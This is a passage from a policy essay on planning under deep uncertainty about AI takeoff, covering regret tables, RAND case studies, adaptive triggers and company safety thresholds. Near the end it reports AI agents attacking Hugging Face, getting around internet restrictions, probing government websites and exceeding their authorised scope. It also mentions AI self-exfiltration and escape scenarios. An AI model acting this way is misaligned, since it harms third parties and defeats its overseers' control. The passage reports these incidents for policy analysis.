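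The analyst also has to define failure. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to software for energy planning, offers several rules, such as counting any result above the 75th percentile as a failure, or any cost more than 20 percent above the baseline. These rules can give very different answers, because the percentile rule counts a quarter of the runs as failures however good the policy is. For a licensing system, a fixed standard such as "working a year before full automation" makes more sense.

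The futures in the published scenario sets were chosen for coherence or variety, whereas a box contains futures in which a particular policy fails. Two futures that look very different can therefore belong in the same box. A box also has none of a story's persuasive detail. But it applies only to that policy, so a government with a different plan would need a new one.

### A choice with three futures

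Once analysts know how each policy performs in each future, they can compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available one for that future. The losses in this table are invented and can be in any agreed unit of harm and cost. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 20 (0) | 15 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |
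| Wait | 100 (80) | 40 (30) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Staged plan | 45 (25) | 10 (0) | 10 (10) | 25 |

In a fast takeoff, waiting has a loss of 100 and the best policy has a loss of 20, so the regret of waiting is 80. The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, 25, although it is the best policy only in a gradual takeoff. A planner who has no probabilities and wants to avoid a serious mistake could choose it for that reason.

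Probabilities can now come back in as thresholds. To keep the algebra short, suppose that only fast takeoff and late arrival are still in play, and let *p* be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected losses are

- act at once: 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*
- wait: 100*p*
- staged plan: 45*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 35*p*.

The staged plan beats waiting if 10 + 35*p* is less than 100*p*, which is true when *p* is above 10/65, or about 15 percent. It beats acting at once if 10 + 35*p* is less than 30 − 10*p*, which is true when *p* is below 20/45, or about 44 percent. Between these two thresholds, the staged plan is the best choice.

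| Probability of fast takeoff | Act at once | Wait | Staged plan | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 13.5 | Wait |
| 20% | 28 | 20 | 17 | Staged plan |
| 40% | 26 | 40 | 24 | Staged plan |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 27.5 | Act at once |

Two officials who put the probability of a fast takeoff at 20 and 40 percent should vote for the same plan, so they have no practical reason to settle their dispute. Officials at 10 and 50 percent do have a reason, because one should want to wait and the other to act at once.

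Even so, the staged plan may be a tolerable compromise for the second pair. By their own estimates, the official at 10 percent would do 3.5 units worse under it than by waiting, and the official at 50 percent would do 2.5 units worse than by acting at once. Giving way completely would leave them 19 and 25 units worse off, respectively.

The example also shows that a Level 3 ranking may not be enough to choose a policy. Someone who puts a fast takeoff at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 48 percent both rank late arrival as more likely, yet they should choose different policies.

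The reverse can happen when gradual takeoff is included again. Suppose one forecaster gives gradual takeoff a 50 percent chance, late arrival 30 percent and fast takeoff 20 percent, while another gives them 20, 50 and 30 percent. They rank two of the three pairs of futures differently, so together they are at Level 4. Both should still choose the staged plan, which has an expected loss of 17 for the first forecaster and 20.5 for the second. Acting at once has expected losses of 20.5 and 24, and waiting has about twice the expected loss of the staged plan.

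### Terrorism insurance

The US Congress faced a dispute of this kind in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought them back by committing the federal government to compensate them for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of every size. When the law came up for renewal, Congress wanted to know whether it saved or cost taxpayers money.

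The answer depended partly on whether a future Congress would compensate property owners who had no insurance when an attack came. In an invented example, an attack causes $20 billion of damage, of which 70 percent is insured if the programme exists and 40 percent if it does not. The uninsured loss is $6 billion with the programme and $12 billion without it. If Congress compensates half of that loss, the programme saves $3 billion in aid, and taxpayers gain as long as it pays insurers less than $3 billion. If Congress compensates nobody, the programme saves no aid, and every dollar it pays insurers is a net cost to taxpayers.

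According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters. Two of them best distinguished the cases in which the law saved money from those in which it did not: the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate, and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of damage, about twice the losses of September 2001. RAND had no basis for predicting what a future Congress would do, so it tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100 percent. The law saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both parameters.

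The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the law would be expensive. They had no way to represent uncertainty about how much Congress would pay the uninsured, so they assumed it would pay nothing. Lempert and colleagues note that almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion.

The study used estimates of the likelihood of attacks from a company that supplies them to insurers. The team then asked how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. This approach is useful for AI forecasting, where probabilities exist but few people trust them. Planners can start from a disputed forecast and measure how wrong it would have to be to change their decision.

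*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) gave the study's interim results for keeping the law, letting it expire, and extending it so that insurers also had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Keeping the law worked better than letting it expire for conventional attacks but did little about the unconventional ones. Simply requiring insurers to cover those too brought little benefit and could damage the market for conventional cover.

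The team then used the simple policy's failure to look for a better one, as the method intends. Insurance Journal (2007) reports that the wider requirement worked better if the government gave insurers firmer assurance that they would not have to pay once total losses passed $100 billion, and lowered the amount they had to pay before federal help began.

Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but this is RAND's assessment of its own work, and the industry that wanted the guarantee also argued for it. Later work supports the central finding, though it also comes from RAND. In *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire*, LaTourrette and Clancy (2014) found that the government would spend less without the programme only if losses exceeded about $50 billion.

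A simple sensitivity test on the compensation rate could have exposed the same weakness in the official estimates. RDM added a search over all 17 parameters at once, which showed that this one mattered and most of the others did not.

### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing region of southern California. Its 2005 plan called for 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water by 2030, and it ignored climate change. Some of the agency's constituents doubted that the climate would change much, so it would have been hard to agree on a plan that depended on one climate forecast.

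RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water, water-saving technology, and the agency's ability to meet its targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

Lempert and colleagues report that only three of six uncertain factors mattered. The plan led to high costs when rain and snow decreased by at least 10 percent, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and the climate reduced imports by more than the agency expected. If any one of these conditions was missing, the plan would do reasonably well. The agency therefore had to decide how much to spend on protection against this combination, and it did not need a probability for every possible climate.

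The team next compared the original plan with six alternatives. Some were fixed for 25 years. Under the others, which were adaptive, the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too large. These are the results for three of the plans.

| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original 2005 plan | about 120 |
| Same first steps, with regular updates | about 30 |
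| Updates, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water now | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the high-cost cases, but it would have been much harder to carry out. RAND had no good data on what the improvements would cost and could only rank them by difficulty, so the managers had to rely on their judgement to make the final choice.

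Most of the drop from 120 cases to 25 came from the promise to update the plan. The extra recycling and storage removed only about five more cases, so the drop is weaker evidence for the value of building them than it first appears. They could still be worth building, because a small overrun counts the same as a disastrous one and the 200 cases are not equally likely.

Lempert and colleagues report that the process built consensus even among people with doubts about climate change. If so, it is a real example of people agreeing on a plan while keeping conflicting rankings, like the two forecasters above. As with the insurance study, the evidence comes from the organisation that did the work.

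### Proposals for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM for AI on similar grounds. Companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals may never agree on how likely a disaster is, and therefore on how much prevention is enough. They can still tell one another what they would do if certain warning signs appeared.

Mengesha complains that AI companies' safety policies deal almost entirely with prevention, through tests of dangerous capabilities, conditions for release, and limits on use. These policies already contain triggers, such as Google DeepMind's alerts for what it calls Critical Capability Levels. Such a trigger depends on measured ability, not a date, so a company can adopt one while its staff disagree about timelines. But each company's triggers govern its own decisions and treat each type of hazard separately. They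 don't cover a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or an AI that copies itself out of a company's control and then fails to improve itself further.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans. To discourage empty promises, participants might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own conditions were met.

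Mengesha supports this with experiments in which groups of people pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. When participants did not know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. A registry would show each participant how the others meant to respond, which might help, but it would not reveal where the threshold is.

The registry would supply much of what an RDM study needs by collecting real policies in a form analysts could test, but it would not replace the study. An expert panel would choose the scenarios, and if the panel overlooked the conditions under which everyone's plans fail together, the filings would not reveal the omission. Scenario discovery searches for those conditions, but it needs a simulation in which plans can succeed or fail.

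Building that simulation is the hard part. The AI Futures Model could provide thousands of simulated takeoffs, but its full-speed estimates assume that no regulation slows the laboratory, so an analyst would have to add the policies and their effects. An agent-based model could instead simulate developers, regulators and the public separately, each following its own rules. It could show a company moving abroad in response to a strict law, or racing because a rival has. But nobody knows what rules these agents should follow. The water team could build on established hydrology, while an AI model would add guesses about politics to a disputed theory of takeoff.

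### What the answer depends on

In the invented comparison, the staged plan's maximum regret was five units lower than that of acting at once, but small changes to the set-up can reverse that result. If the staged plan's loss in a fast takeoff were 51 instead of 45, its regret there would be 31, and acting at once would have the lower maximum regret, at 30. No estimate of the damage from a takeoff is nearly that precise.

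Leaving out a future can have the same effect. Without late arrival, the largest regret is 5 for acting at once and 25 for the staged plan. A planner whose scenarios include no stall or long delay would therefore tend to favour early action, and might not notice that this preference came from the choice of scenarios.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose someone adds a crash programme with losses of 5 in a fast takeoff, 60 in a gradual one and 90 if AI arrives late. Its largest regret is 90, which makes it the second-worst option. But it lowers the best achievable loss in a fast takeoff from 20 to 5, which raises the staged plan's regret there from 25 to 40. Acting at once then has the smallest maximum regret, although its losses and the staged plan's are unchanged. Expected loss avoids this problem because adding a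 policy doesn't change the expected loss of the others.

The best policy also depends on the decision rule, even among rules meant to work without forecasts. A planner who wants the smallest possible loss in the worst case should act at once, because that policy loses at most 30 and the staged plan loses up to 45. A planner who gives each future a probability of one third has no reason to prefer either, because each policy's losses add up to 65 across the futures.

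People who disagree about values will assign different losses. Suppose an investor thinks unnecessary regulation does twice as much harm as the table assumes, so the losses in the late future are 60 for acting at once and 20 for the staged plan. If only the fast and late futures are considered, the staged plan is now best for a *p* between 27 and 62 percent. The official at 20 percent should then wait, while the official at 40 percent should choose the staged plan, so they no longer agree. The parties can use the analysis to see that they disagree about the harm of regulation and not about the speed of takeoff, but they can't use it to settle who is right.

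A single extreme future can also determine the choice under minimax regret, the rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose we add a future in which takeoff happens within days and AI escapes control, with a loss of 8,000 for acting at once, 9,000 for the staged plan and 10,000 for waiting. The staged plan's regret in that future is 1,000, much larger than any figure already in the table, so acting at once wins, however improbable that future is. This is a good reason to share Toby Ord's suspicion of least-regret plans.

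Asking how probable the disaster must be to justify acting at once gives a more sensible answer. If the only alternative to the extreme future is late arrival, the staged plan does 20 units better than acting at once when AI arrives late and 1,000 units worse when the disaster happens. The staged plan is therefore better as long as the probability of disaster is below 20/1,020, or about 2 percent. A disagreement about whether the probability is above or below 2 percent then bears on the decision. Instead of using minimax regret, RDM studies can also count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some tolerable level, although that count again depends on how analysts sampled the futures.

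Sampling cannot reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. GATE does not model a software intelligence explosion, so scenario discovery could not identify one as a cause of failure even after a million runs. The official estimates in the insurance debate had a similar gap, which RAND could fill only because someone had thought of aid to the uninsured. Running several models with different equations gives some protection, but not against a mechanism that none of the modellers has imagined, which is the Level 5 case.

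A takeoff model can also produce futures that could never happen, as Betz's objection to model-based scenarios implies. A government might then spend heavily to protect a policy against a category of futures that are all impossible.

For a choice like the licensing system, these faults matter most when the thresholds are close together or close to someone's actual forecast. A policy that is best at any probability from 5 to 80 percent can still be the right choice when the loss estimates are rough and the model is poor. But choosing a policy that is best only from 15 to 44 percent requires better evidence about takeoff than anyone now has, unless the government can start with steps it can change later.

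## Adaptive plans, indicators and triggers

A government that cannot tell which kind of takeoff is coming can take a first step now and decide in advance what would trigger the next step. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, calls this planning "conditional on observed developments" instead of planning by date. Such a plan can work without an agreed timeline, but it needs a measure that people trust and enough time to act between the warning and the event.

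### Planning to change course

Warren Walker and others set out Dynamic Adaptive Policymaking in 2001. Planners first define their objectives and what would count as success, then make a basic plan. Next they protect the plan by reducing its likely harms, hedging against uncertain ones, seizing likely opportunities and trying to shape events in its favour. They then choose signposts, the indicators to monitor, and triggers, the values at which they will act. Finally, they prepare actions to defend the plan as it stands, correct it or exploit good news. The most drastic action is a full reassessment, for when the plan's main assumptions have failed.

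In the licensing example, the basic plan might be a small office that tests AI models before release. The government could hedge by drafting a licensing law without bringing it into force. The signpost might be the best model's time horizon, and the trigger might be that horizon reaching 40 hours, at which point the law would take effect.

This method gives little guidance on the order of actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) therefore combines it with a second method built around the adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", and it differs between scenarios. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with a transfer station wherever one action reaches its tipping point and another has to take over.

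In one invented example, the current policy fails after four years and has four possible replacements. Two work for a century in every scenario, one fails after about five more years, and one works unless a particular scenario occurs. A planner can choose that last policy, which may be cheaper, as long as someone watches for the scenario and the planner is ready to switch to another policy. For Dutch water management, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing plan would last about 30 years and that improvements would add about ten.

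Sell-by dates suit AI policies because planners can define the tipping point as an AI capability. For example, voluntary testing by companies might stop being adequate once AI can do a month of research alone, so licensing would have to be ready before then.

There is little evidence that these methods work. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on a simplified version of the Dutch case, and they quote an older warning that following one plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works unless a rival plan runs in parallel. The best support comes from simulations such as the California water study.

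### Ranking futures as evidence arrives

A reader of Kwakkel's article objected that people who can list several futures can usually find some basis for ranking them. Kwakkel replied that decisions about long-lived infrastructure involve people with different beliefs, who typically disagree about how probable a scenario is. New evidence can sometimes help them agree on a ranking.

Suppose official A gives a slowdown a 20 percent probability, a steady trend 30 percent and a takeoff 50 percent, while official B gives them 50, 30 and 20 percent, ranking the three futures in the opposite order. Both agree that a full year with a doubling time below three months would have a 5 percent chance of happening in a slowdown, 20 percent on a steady trend and 60 percent in a takeoff. If such a year occurs, each official can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying their probability for each future by the chance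 of such a year in that future, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

| | Slowdown | Steady trend | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| A after | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| B before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B after | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Both officials now rank takeoff first and slowdown last. They still disagree about the numbers, but as a pair they have moved from Level 4 to Level 3.

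Evidence has to be strong enough to outweigh the officials' initial disagreement. B initially thought a slowdown 2.5 times as likely as a takeoff, so B would still have thought a slowdown more likely after an observation that was only twice as likely in a takeoff as in a slowdown. The officials also have to agree on what the observation means. Someone who thinks time horizons are no guide to real research would give the observation the same probability in all three futures and learn nothing from it. It helps to write down these probabilities before the data arrive, when nobody knows whose view will be supported.

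For AI, the most useful observations compare progress with what goes into it.

| Observation over a year or more | Slowdown | Steady trend | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon doublings | Take longer and longer | Take about the same time | Keep getting faster |
| Progress for a given growth in compute and staff | Shrinks | Stays about the same | Grows |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Levels off, or rises while progress slows | May rise without changing the pace | Rises, and the pace rises with it |

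As the last row shows, a high level of automation is not enough to identify a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed fits the takeoff column better than the others, but it would also fit a single jump followed by a new steady trend. A second acceleration of similar size, again without faster growth in compute, would be much harder to explain as a single jump. An industry-wide pause would look like a slowdown in the first row, so monitors also need to know when companies have held back.

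The choice of indicator affects how early the warning comes. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes simulations of strong climate change in the Netherlands. In half of the simulated series, a statistically significant trend in the yearly rainfall deficit appeared between about 2025 and 2035, whereas the signal in average summer river flow appeared about ten years later. Measures close to the cause tend to change earlier and contain less noise than measures of damage, but measures of damage do more to convince the people who have to act.

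The automation of AI research is an early indicator of takeoff because it is close to the cause, while job losses and productivity statistics measure later effects. The problem with tracking research automation is that the companies own the data.

### RAND's triggers and current measurements

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of concrete triggers: AI that can complete multiweek software engineering projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

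The first trigger does not specify a success rate. If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks, the target is 80 hours. In spring 2026, METR estimated the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Going from 16 hours to 80 takes 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at a doubling time of 131 days. But few managers would say that a system can complete projects if it fails half of them. On the simplest version of METR's curve, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so reaching 80 hours at an 80 percent success rate would take two more doublings, or almost nine more months.

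"On its own" also needs a definition. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", yet people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

The closest public measure for the second trigger is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Nobody outside the company can repeat them.

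A straight line through the two readings reaches 50 percent by February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches it by late October 2026. Two readings are too few to tell which shape is right, or whether the share will level off before 50 percent.

The definition of "substantially automated" makes an even larger difference. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic would have passed the trigger if the measure were the share of code Claude writes, but would be about halfway there if it were the share of the work Claude leads. The trigger also doesn't specify whether it applies to one company or the whole field.

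These ambiguities would do more damage if responses were automatic, but Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. In Walker's terms, both RAND triggers lead to a reassessment rather than a prepared action. This avoids a rash response to a faulty measurement, but it postpones the whole argument about what to do until after the warning.

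### Whether a trigger leaves enough time

*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, separates the early signal, the trigger at which people decide to change course, and the threshold at which harm begins. A trigger is useful only if

detection lag + decision lag + implementation lag < time from trigger to threshold.

The detection lag is the delay before anyone knows that AI has reached the trigger. The other two lags are the time needed to agree on a response and the time needed to put it into effect.

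If the trigger is a time horizon of 40 hours (one working week) and the threshold is 2,000 hours (one working year), the time horizon must grow 50-fold, or double 5.6 times, between the two. The table compares three doubling times for an institution that needs 24 months in total.

| Doubling time | Months from trigger to threshold | Result for a 24-month response | Latest trigger that would work |
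|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 36.3 | 12.3 months to spare | 151 hours |
| 4 months | 22.6 | 1.4 months late | 31 hours |
| 89 days | 16.5 | 7.5 months late | 7 hours |

The institution finishes in time only at the slowest rate. The last column gives the latest horizon at which it could start and still finish by the threshold. At the fastest rate, that horizon is about 7 hours, which METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026. An institution that thinks this rate is plausible and wants to be ready for it therefore cannot wait for a trigger.

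An accelerating trend leaves even less time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, AI's time horizon grows from 40 to 2,000 hours in 17.9 months instead of 22.6. If METR's estimate is half the true value, monitors notice the trigger one doubling late, a delay of more than six months at the slowest rate and about three at the fastest. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

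A lower trigger gives more time to act but causes more false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome responses. A government might hire and train inspectors on a weak signal, since they would be useful anyway, but wait for a strong one before restricting research. Haasnoot and colleagues also accept that waiting for any signal can be too risky when an action takes a long time and delay would be disastrous. They give the example of flood defences, which can take 20 to 30 years to build.

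### Whether companies keep to their triggers

The timing condition assumes that someone will act when AI reaches the trigger. AI companies are the best place to check this assumption, because they adopted capability thresholds before governments did. Mengesha explains why companies might not keep to their thresholds. Fixed triggers limit managers' freedom to act, and that freedom is valuable in a race. A vague policy also leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators, and a false alarm creates pressure to relax the rules.

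Mengesha's paper describes the companies' policies as firmly committing them to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

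A pause under the new policy therefore depends on how close rivals are as well as on safety. If three companies are within a few weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so a rule like this would not require any of them to stop. A government whose plan relied on the old pledge would have lost that protection even if AI's abilities had not changed.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is more encouraging. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, confirms that the model was designated Critical on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The threshold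 therefore led to new restrictions but did not prevent the release. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months before the Critical designation, so a law that took two years to prepare would have missed the whole interval.

OpenAI's broader pauses followed incidents. Its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that they were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributes the September stop to an agent that got around internet restrictions, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a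 later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic also suspended some risky training for several weeks that summer, so dropping the pledge did not rule out pausing.

These cases suggest that companies can respond within weeks and will accept some losses when a failure is visible. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a measurement alone, when there has been no incident and a rival is close behind. The companies also kept control of the decisions and could end a pause or rewrite a threshold themselves. Mengesha proposes a bond that a company would lose if it ignored its own trigger. This would make such reversals more expensive, but only if an outsider judged whether AI had reached the trigger.

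### Preparing before the trigger

Planners can meet the timing condition by moving the trigger or by shortening the response. Suppose the 24 months consist of 3 to detect the change, 9 to pass a law and 12 to hire staff and build a testing centre. If the government passes a dormant law now and keeps a small trained team, the second and third stages might take 1 month and 5 months. The total would then fall to 9 months, which is short enough at all three doubling times.

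The case for doing this is strongest if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts 18 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a 24-month response begun at the start would arrive six months after takeoff ended, and a 9-month response would arrive halfway through. If takeoff lasted only a few months, even the prepared government would be too late unless it had acted on an earlier sign, such as the share of research that AI leads. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. They take this as a reason to start at once with whatever can be done quickly.

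Preparation is expensive if takeoff is slow. Suppose that staying ready costs 2 units a year and that an unprepared government would lose an extra 40 in a fast takeoff. Readiness is then worth paying for if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5 percent a year. If none comes for 20 years, the government will have spent 40 units, as much as the loss it was trying to avoid. Mengesha warns that monitoring systems without steady funding decay into occasional check-ins, so the government may also get less for its money than it expects.

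Sarma and colleagues worry more about premature regulation than about the cost of staying ready. Compliance costs favour large companies over new ones, limits on open models concentrate power, and badly written rules can hamper defensive uses of AI. Nobody can measure how much research regulation prevents. They add that fear of catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

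This gives a government reason to treat capacity and restrictions separately. Expert staff, independent tests and access to company data are useful in a slow takeoff too, so the government can pay for them now. Strict limits on development make sense mainly if timelines are short, and they can wait for a trigger as long as the law and the people to enforce it are already in place. Payments to displaced workers can also wait until jobs disappear, but work on the legislation, funding and retraining programmes behind them needs to start early, since Sarma and colleagues estimate that these take years to set up.
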